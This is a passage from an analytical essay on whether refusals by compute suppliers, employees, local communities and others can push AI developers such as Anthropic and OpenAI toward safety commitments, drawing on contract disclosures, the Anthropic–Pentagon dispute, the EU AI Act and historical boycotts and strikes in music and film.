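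The companies that are hardest to replace are also the furthest from the developers in the supply chain. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI. If ASML wanted OpenAI to accept outside testing, it would need matching terms in four contracts. It also can't take back machines it has already sold, though it could stop servicing them. Microsoft, by contrast, already has a contract with OpenAI and can switch off the machines it rents out.

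### Why compute is easier to control than data

Researchers in compute governance, which treats computing power ("compute") as a means of overseeing AI, have written mostly for governments. The field's standard statement, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that compute has physical properties that data and algorithms lack. A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can count chips, and only one customer can use a chip at a time. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of a dataset can make more.

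A cloud company can even estimate how large a model its customer could be training without looking at the customer's data. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

That is about 35 times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. But the cloud company would need to know more than the number of chips, because a developer can also use the same chips to answer users' questions. And if a developer split its work between four cloud companies, each would see only part of the total.

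In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing and cut off those that break the rules. They expected governments to write the rules. A supplier that set its own conditions would use the same tools without government backing, and could enforce the conditions only if it was willing to lose a sale.

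Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people reach any given level of capability over time, although the largest buyers still get there first. Conditions on compute therefore work better for the newest models than for older capabilities that have become cheap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes secure processors that could enforce rules on the chips themselves. These would let a chip designer such as Nvidia keep some control over its chips after selling them.

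### How a condition would work

A cloud company would first have to know its customer, including who was using chips rented through an intermediary. The contract would then need a term about conduct that both sides could apply. "Develop AI responsibly" would be too vague. A better term might require the developer to let a named outside laboratory test any model trained on more than a set amount of compute, and to publish the results before releasing the model.

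The developer would report each large training run and send the supplier the laboratory's confirmation that it had done the tests. If the confirmation didn't arrive, the supplier could give the developer 30 days to fix the problem, then hold back new capacity, and suspend existing capacity only as a last resort. Suspension comes last because a sudden shutdown would harm the many people and institutions that depend on the developer's services, such as hospitals, and a supplier that knew this would hesitate to carry out its threat.

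### Conditions that suppliers have actually set

Nvidia appears to have tried the first step, choosing who may use its chips, though for commercial reasons. In July 2026 it launched a programme that commits it to renting capacity in new AI data centres and guarantees their owners a minimum revenue. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of the cloud companies involved to lease its chips only to customers it approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals because partners resented its interference and people at Nvidia worried about antitrust scrutiny.

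Nvidia denied pausing the programme, and a spokesperson said it was still in place and evolving. The denial doesn't settle whether Nvidia had demanded a veto over customers. If the report is right, even the world's leading chip designer met resistance when it asked for a veto in return for guaranteeing its partners income. A veto based on safety would probably raise the same antitrust questions.

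After his company SpaceX agreed in May to rent the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". This sounds like a safety condition, but Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not include it. SpaceX later argued to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to file the agreements, so the public can't check whether they contain the clause. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Musk did not describe a test that Anthropic could pass or a way for it to appeal.

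SpaceX has a simpler way to withdraw. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies have told investors. Under the terms that Anthropic disclosed in October, either side can end the agreements without giving a reason, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. In May, Musk gave a commercial reason why SpaceX might do so. He said that the short term had been SpaceX's idea and that the company might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

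PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Under the bargaining model, if Anthropic saw a 20% chance that SpaceX would pull out, it should accept any safety commitment costing less than $600 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The most it should accept is probably higher now, because Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX at full capacity has risen from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion since PitchBook made its estimate.

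The shortage of compute also makes the threat believable. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, and in June The Information reported that Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute. A supplier that can quickly replace a customer loses little by turning one away. This may change if shortages ease. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler thinks companies that mainly sell compute could then come under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*.

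But SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic met a safety demand, it would have good reason to doubt that SpaceX would keep supplying it, because SpaceX might want the chips back anyway.

Microsoft offers better evidence that a cloud company will enforce a rule about conduct. In September 2025 it disabled some services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but journalists did much of the checking for violations. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. The unit was a far smaller customer than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the suspension cost Microsoft little.

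Lenders and investors attach many conditions to their money, but the known ones protect that money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This could work against safety, because Anthropic might lose funding if it delayed a model for more testing and missed a target as a result.

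Insurers seem a more natural source of safety terms than suppliers, because they pay when something goes wrong, but some larger insurers have sought to avoid covering AI. In late 2025 Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does sell cover for AI agents that pass its audits, though mainly to businesses that build products on other companies' models. Developers may also manage without insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle legal claims.

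### What Anthropic's contracts let each side end

Anthropic had to describe its supply contracts when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) summarises the main terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft as of 2 November. The table adds the SpaceX terms that Cape Fear Advisors describes.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Disclosed ways out |
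|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can spend less but must pay the difference |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can cancel any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
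| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The rights to exit in the first three rows belong to Anthropic. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic over safety without a contractual right to do so, Amazon would probably be in breach, and Anthropic could then abandon the rest of its $110 billion commitment. A large cloud company that wants a safety condition therefore needs to write it into the contract at the start, or wait until the developer asks for more capacity.

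Such opportunities come up often. Google signed its deal in March 2026 and amended it through October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new or amended agreements after June added about $245 billion in minimum obligations across all its suppliers. Conditions are also normal in these contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on unmet conditions or is open to termination. The filing's examples of conditions are a supplier's ability to secure financing, facilities or regulatory approval, and a safety test could in principle be added.

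A developer short of compute might well accept a supplier's conditions. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026, which left it short of capacity. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its long-term contract prices.

Long-term contracts can also make safety commitments more expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for compute even if its customers leave. It owes $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, or about $5.8 billion a month. Promising to delay a new model would cost Anthropic some of the revenue it needs for those payments. In the bargaining model, the contracts raise c, the cost of the commitment, so suppliers would do better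 to ask for inspection than for delay.

### Suppliers that are also investors or competitors

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, helps explain why the largest suppliers are unlikely to ask for either. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the filing with the accounts of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's yearly commitments equal about 4.1% of revenue at Google's parent company, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. All three could afford to lose those sales. Smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic much more, and its commitments equal 39% of Broadcom's revenue and 63% of SpaceX's.

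Amazon has far more to lose as an investor than as a supplier. It values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. If a public refusal over safety reduced that value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $11.9 billion, more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft has a similar conflict of interest over OpenAI, in which it holds a large stake.

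An investor could have the opposite motive if it thought a reckless developer would eventually lose the investor's money. Shareholders normally act on such worries by voting, but Anthropic's suppliers have given up that option. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting shares. Amazon and Google therefore have to rely mainly on contracts, including those for compute, for formal influence over Anthropic's conduct.

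Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. If Anthropic slows down, Google loses as an investor but may gain as a competitor. A safety condition from Google would invite suspicion, perhaps from competition authorities too, that Google was trying to hold back a rival. Google could make its safety motive more believable by first applying the condition to its own developer, Google DeepMind.

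### Communities that refuse data centres

Residents near a proposed data centre seldom own shares in the developer, so they have fewer reasons to accommodate it. They have leverage through planning permission, water connections, local tax deals and influence over utilities. Their opposition has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. An interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described data centres as a big issue in the 2026 elections.

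Most opponents of data centres want to protect their electricity bills, water, quiet and farmland. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, so that officials could study their effects on the grid, bills and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in Jay. The same month, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires a public vote before the city creates large tax-subsidy districts, but it did not stop the campus that Vantage was already building there for OpenAI and Oracle.

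Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the two causes. In March 2026 they proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect people from AI's dangers, job losses and higher bills. Congress has not passed the moratorium, which would have compelled companies by law. But a town council could make a similar demand itself by refusing a permit until the data centre's main tenant agreed to outside testing. A court might strike down such a condition, because conditions under American planning law are generally expected to relate to the development's effects on the area.

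Communities have won more on the issues they care about most. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Three months earlier, it had abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local opposition. Anthropic has publicly committed to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres, according to Global Data Center Hub. These pledges show that companies will pay to make a site acceptable, though local opposition is probably not the only reason for them.

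The pledges also show why safety may be neglected. A company can compensate a data centre's neighbours, and once it has addressed their concerns about bills and water, many of them have no other reason to object. Neighbours who held out for a safety commitment would also face a free-rider problem, since they would give up jobs and tax revenue for a benefit shared by the whole world.

### Other sites, other clouds and other chips

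A developer can also get round a refusal by redesigning the data centre instead of moving it. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre planned outside the city that would have used the city's water. Its developer kept the site and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Some of Anthropic's planned facilities will have their own gas-fired power stations, so a refusal by a local utility may not stop them either. Anthropic has also expressed interest in SpaceX's plans to put data centres in orbit.

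These alternatives take time, and delay is expensive for a company that is short of capacity. A town's refusal can therefore still be costly, but the developer will compare the cost of making a commitment with the cost of the delay, not with the value of the whole data centre. If many towns refused at once, fewer good sites would be left and delay would cost more.

Cloud capacity is easier to replace than the size of the contracts suggests. The minimum Anthropic must spend with Google is less than 14% of its total spending commitments, though it also gets Google-designed chips through Broadcom. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it is much less vulnerable to pressure from Nvidia than a developer whose software works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI is reducing its dependence on Nvidia by designing a chip with Broadcom.

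However, most of these substitutes don't reduce dependence on TSMC, because it manufactures the leading chips for all the designers. The best company to set a safety condition would therefore be one that sells to every developer, competes with none of them and has no close substitute. TSMC would lose a lot by setting one. Its customers trust it with their designs because it stays neutral between them, and a condition would give them a new reason to pay Samsung or Intel to catch up.

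Huawei's chips are another possible substitute, mainly for developers outside the United States. The Information reported in September 2026 that Malaysia was considering them for a national AI programme despite American warnings. Government export controls, not a private refusal by ASML, stop Huawei's manufacturing partners from buying ASML's most advanced machines. An American developer that moved to Huawei to escape a condition set by TSMC would lose a lot of performance and face legal trouble, but a Chinese developer that already uses Huawei's chips would not need to move.

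## The case against refusal

When a developer loses an input, it usually looks for a substitute, such as another cloud company, another engineer or synthetic data. Good substitutes weaken the refusers' bargaining position, but critics of refusal worry more that the substitute may be worse for safety than the person or company that refused.

### Who takes the job instead

Critics of refusal most often make their case about jobs. The people most likely to turn down a frontier developer are those who worry most about what it is building. If they all stay away, the company will hire people who worry less, and it may have nobody left who objects when managers want to skip a test. On this view, a careful engineer should take the job because otherwise someone less careful will do the same work.

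To test this argument, we need to compare what she would do with what her replacement would do, and then add any effect her refusal has on the employer's costs and on other people's norms:

effect of refusing = (R − W) + K + N

W is the effect her own work would have on safety, and R is the effect of her replacement's work. K is the effect of the employer's extra costs on safety, and N is the effect on what other people consider acceptable. A positive total means her refusal makes the world safer.

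Whether refusing a job reduces harm can depend on the job, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, an engineer turns down an offer to make a company's next model more capable. Her replacement is less careful but also less skilled, so does slightly less damage overall. The company takes months to fill the post, which slows it down a little, and two of her friends decide not to apply. In the second, a candidate turns down an offer to test models for dangerous abilities. Her replacement misses problems that she would have caught, and the company releases a model with less testing while the post is vacant.

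| | Engineer | Safety tester |
|---|---|---|
| Her own work (W) | −10 | +10 |
| Her replacement's work (R) | −9 | +6 |
| Difference (R − W) | +1 | −4 |
| Employer's costs (K) | +1 | −1 |
| Norms (N) | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of refusing | +3 | −4 |

The engineer's refusal helps and the tester's does harm. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours gives similar advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which draws on three surveys of experts. It thinks that jobs in safety research, security and governance at these companies can be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It recommends avoiding most other jobs there, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly speed up AI.

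80,000 Hours also rejects the idea that harmful work doesn't matter if someone else would do it. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if the work will get done either way. Scarcity is also a reason not to refuse a safety job, since a good tester is hard to replace.

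The disagreement is largely about whether W is positive for safety jobs. Some opponents of the companies think that safety work mostly makes models easier to sell and gives managers an excuse to keep building bigger ones. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this, saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, has helped to control models but has arguably sped up the whole field. If the tester's work did more to speed up AI than to make it safe, W would be negative and she would be right to refuse.

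A careful employee may also become less careful. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change people's views for bad reasons, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Its favourable view of safety jobs should itself be treated with some caution because, as it discloses, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. It last revised the advice substantially in August 2024, when AI did much less of the companies' research than it does now.

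The calculation changes if the tester makes her refusal conditional. Suppose she will take the job only if the company admits outside testers, which would be worth 30 on the same scale. With a 20% chance of success, her refusal is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8, so it now helps on average. It does so as long as the chance of success is at least about 12%. One applicant probably doesn't have that much influence, but a team of testers might. If the company rejected the team's demand, though, it would lose all of them.

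### When pressure on one developer helps another

The same problem can arise between companies. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that an unusually responsible developer could reduce risk by moving faster, if this kept less cautious ones from taking the lead. A strike or boycott that slowed that developer would then do harm. That developer may also be the easiest to pressure, because its managers and staff already care about safety.

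The main test of this worry came in 2026, when Anthropic itself refused a customer's demand. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

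On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

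Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

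The government's response threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the contract in dispute. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

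The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced on 1 May, names eight companies that will provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It also lists avoiding dependence on any one AI vendor as an aim. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that Anthropic was absent because of the dispute over its restrictions. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

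Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it a risk under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other label two to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

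On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But even if Anthropic wins, it might not get the work back, because Lin's ruling, the more favourable of the two, still leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

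### What the Pentagon dispute implies for refusing developers

In the bargaining model, Anthropic was the refuser and the Pentagon was its target. With only one refuser, p was close to 1, but the Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere, so S was close to V. A publisher or cloud company that refuses a developer alone has the same weakness. If all eight other companies had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without the leading American suppliers.

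Anthropic had more influence where its product was harder to replace. In April it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, less than two months after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. News reports around that time indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

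Anthropic also couldn't take back what it had already delivered. Lin found that the company can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Publishers are in a similar position after a developer has trained on their text, but cloud companies are not.

The government's retaliation is less relevant to most people who might refuse a developer. OpenAI can dismiss a researcher or stop buying from a supplier, but it can't order every federal agency to avoid them. The risk would be greater if a refusal interrupted a developer's military work, because the government might then intervene for the developer. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

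A refusal can also benefit the target's rivals, not only the refuser's. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, its competitors won the business. If publishers withhold text from Anthropic, other publishers may sell it theirs, but OpenAI may also win some of Anthropic's customers. If OpenAI has made no similar safety commitment, the refusal may move customers to a less careful company without making either company safer.

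The best reply is to make the same demand of every developer. Suppose outside testing costs a developer 2 directly, plus 6 in sales lost to rivals that release their models without waiting for tests. If refusers target this developer alone, with S = 90 and p = 0.6, it will accept a cost of at most 6, so it rejects testing at a cost of 8. If they target all the developers, customers have no better alternative, so S rises to 95 and the most each developer will accept falls to 3. But testing now costs only 2, because no rival can skip it, so each developer should agree. A supplier that sells to every developer could make this demand by putting the same term in all its contracts.

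A rival that takes the business may also face boycotts and resignations. OpenAI's deal drew many more people into the QuitGPT boycott, and two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in October over Google's agreement. Employees of both companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that Google's contract limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the report is right, the Pentagon accepted from Google some version of the restrictions it had rejected from Anthropic. But one of the researchers who resigned considered Google's oversight inadequate, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's refusal led to those limits.

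### What law can do that refusal cannot

Private groups find it hard to make the same demand of every developer, and some critics conclude that these groups should campaign for laws instead. A law can bind developers that no refuser could influence, including any willing to take the customers of a more careful rival. It also removes the free-rider problem.

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,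 whichever is higher, under Article 101.

A private refusal could at best win some of this. A supplier can punish a broken promise only by giving up a customer, whereas the Commission loses no revenue when it fines a developer.

The fine itself may be less of a threat than it sounds. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If the developer saw a 20% chance of paying it, the expected cost would be €300 million. Based on PitchBook's estimate, the same chance of losing SpaceX's data centres would have an expected cost to Anthropic of at least $600 million. The power to restrict sales is the bigger threat. If Europe provided a fifth of the developer's turnover, a ban would cost it €10 billion of revenue a year.

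Governments can also act faster than any boycott has. Constantin reports that in June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. But new laws take longer to make than a refusal, which employees or suppliers can begin as soon as they agree to it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained these powers over developers more than five years later.

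Even the AI Act, which applies to models offered in Europe, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin points out. A European developer that refused to let an army use its model for autonomous weapons would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did. Private refusal may therefore be the only safeguard against the two uses that Anthropic refused.

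Governments can use their powers against safety restrictions too. In June a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. Any argument for leaving AI safety to the law has to account for cases where the government is a customer asking for fewer limits.

Supporters of refusal can also reply that private pressure helps to produce laws, for example by drawing politicians' attention. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did draw their attention, though so far that has led to proposals and hearings rather than a safety law.

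Private pressure might also work by changing what developers want from legislators. Once a developer has accepted a costly commitment, it has a commercial reason to support a law that imposes the same cost on its rivals. Legislators can also see that the commitment is practical, because a company is already keeping it. Something similar happened with safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards it would require as its models became more capable, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such policies.

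Anthropic adopted its policy voluntarily, so the example shows how a commitment can spread into law, but not that a refusal can start the process. A private commitment could also delay legislation, if companies persuade politicians that they are already dealing with the problem. Refusers could guard against this by demanding that the developer publicly support a law requiring the same commitment from all developers. A developer that already had to keep the commitment would lose little by supporting such a law, and its support might help the refusers reach companies they cannot pressure directly.

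## What earlier refusals won

Most refusals aimed at AI developers are too recent for their results to be known. Seven older refusals, which have had time to succeed or fail, resemble methods that people could use against a developer. Three were disputes over money and working conditions in music and film. In a fourth, pharmaceutical companies refused to supply drugs for executions. In the other three, scientists and engineers refused to do military work or protested against it.

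It is often hard to tell whether a refusal caused what followed. The other side may have given in because it needed what was withheld or because the publicity embarrassed it, or it may have been about to change anyway.

### Songwriters and radio stations, 1941

The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) sells collective licences to anyone who performs its members' songs for profit. University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* explains that by 1940 ASCAP represented nearly all American songwriters and music publishers. Radio stations paid it 5% of their advertising revenue.

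ASCAP then demanded much higher fees, though accounts differ on the amount. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* describes a tripling. Time's 1941 report on the settlement put the demand at 7.5% of the networks' commercial revenue, on which they had previously paid nothing.

The broadcasters had prepared by founding a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939 and setting aside $1.5 million for new music. On 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs rather than pay the new price. Time put ASCAP's catalogue at about two million compositions and BMI's at 200,000. BMI had too few songs, and many of them were poor, so stations also played old songs that were out of copyright, Latin American music, and the country and blues songs that ASCAP had not bothered to license.

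The replacement songs were worse than ASCAP's, but they were good enough to keep stations on the air, partly because all the networks had dropped ASCAP's music together and listeners could not easily find it elsewhere. That changed in May, when the Mutual network signed with ASCAP. According to Time's *Radio*, Mutual agreed to pay 3% of its gross receipts for four years and 3.5% after that. NBC and CBS held out until the end of October and got a better price, 2.75% of net receipts.

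That was little more than a third of what ASCAP had asked for. ASCAP lost $4 million in revenue that year because of the dispute, and expected to earn at least $1 million a year less than under the old contracts. In the bargaining model, p was close to 1 because the members had already handed ASCAP their rights, but the broadcasters had spent more than a year raising S.

The government weakened ASCAP too. In December 1940 the attorney general announced criminal antitrust proceedings against ASCAP, BMI, NBC and CBS, as *MONOPOLY IN MUSIC TRADE* reported at the time. A court entered a consent decree against ASCAP on 4 March 1941, and the US Department of Justice (2001) was still revising its terms sixty years later. The decree would probably have limited ASCAP's power even if the stations had kept playing its songs. But the decree didn't set the new price, which depended more on the broadcasters'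 ability to manage without ASCAP.

BMI also outlived the dispute. Its investment in neglected styles paid off after the war, when those styles became rhythm and blues, country and eventually rock and roll (Oxford University Press, 2014). By the 1950s many ASCAP members were anxious about their declining status, according to *The ASCAP-BMI Feud, Status Panic, and the Struggle for Cold War Consensus* (2021). An AI developer that builds a replacement for publishers' text during a dispute could likewise keep using it afterwards.

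### The musicians' recording ban, 1942–44

The American Federation of Musicians had more success the following year. Records played on the radio and in jukeboxes were replacing work that might once have gone to live bands, and the union wanted record companies to pay for the lost work. On 1 August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, stopped members from making commercial recordings. Union bands dominated popular music, so the companies lost nearly all the musicians they wanted. Members could still play live, including on the radio, which made the ban much easier to keep up than an ordinary strike.

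Record companies reissued old recordings, issued unreleased ones, and recorded singers backed by choirs instead of bands. Decca settled first, in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor, which had larger back catalogues, held out until November 1944. A month earlier, Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent to five cents depending on its price. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians to give free concerts. For more than a year the companies had resisted paying, so they probably would not have created the fund without the ban. The loss of new recordings must have been the main pressure on them, because a wartime strike against the entertainment industry brought bad publicity mainly to the union.

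Petrillo did better than ASCAP partly because the record companies' substitutes got worse with time. Their stock of old recordings ran down and contained no new songs, whereas BMI could keep adding to its catalogue. After Decca settled, its rivals also had to compete with a company that could record new hits with a full band. The royalty was also low, at no more than a few cents a record.

The union fund lasted only a few years in its original form. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 made it unlawful by restricting employers' payments to unions. The union banned recording again in 1948, and the dispute ended with a new fund, run by an independent trustee, that still pays for free concerts.

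But the ban may have left musicians with less work in the long run. Audiences got used to singers without big bands, and big bands declined after the war, partly because of the ban. In both music disputes, the refusal gave listeners a reason to try other music.

### The Hollywood strikes, 2023

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, had a stronger position than the musicians because its members stopped all writing for the major studios. More than 11,500 writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and continued until November. Like the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave later that month, the writers and actors could not be replaced quickly. Studios could show old films, unscripted programmes and foreign series, but most American scripted production stopped.

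The Writers Guild of America's *The Campaign* compares the union's demands with the studios' last offer before the strike. The guild had asked for limits on using AI to write scripts and on training AI with members' work. The studios rejected these limits and offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

The agreement that settled the Hollywood writers' strike protects writers' credit and their freedom not to use AI. Under it, AI cannot write or rewrite scripts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023). Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the studio must tell them if any material it gives them is AI-generated. The actors won rules requiring their consent, and usually payment, before a studio makes or uses a digital replica of them.

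The writers did not win a ban on studios training AI on their work, Good Morning America reported. The guild kept only the right to argue that its contract or existing law already forbids such training.

The strikes probably won most of these terms, since the studios had offered so little beforehand. But some protection might have come without them. The directors' union secured a promise in June, without striking, that AI would not replace its members' duties, although the studios were then trying to stop the writers' strike from spreading. Studios also gave up fairly little by accepting AI limits in 2023, because the models wrote poor scripts and the US Copyright Office would not register material that had no human author.

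The writers benefited from combining AI with their other demands. A strike over AI alone would have asked members to give up nearly five months of income to prevent a harm that most had not yet suffered. Because they were already striking over pay, they could add AI terms with little extra sacrifice. Safety-minded employees at a developer might similarly do better in a union that also bargains over pay, provided they could stop other members from trading the safety demand away.

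The writers' contract ran only until 1 May 2026, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. An expiry date helps a union because it can seek stronger terms and threaten another strike when the contract ends. But as AI improves, the same limits become more expensive for studios at each renewal, and writers may become easier to replace.

### Drug companies and American executions

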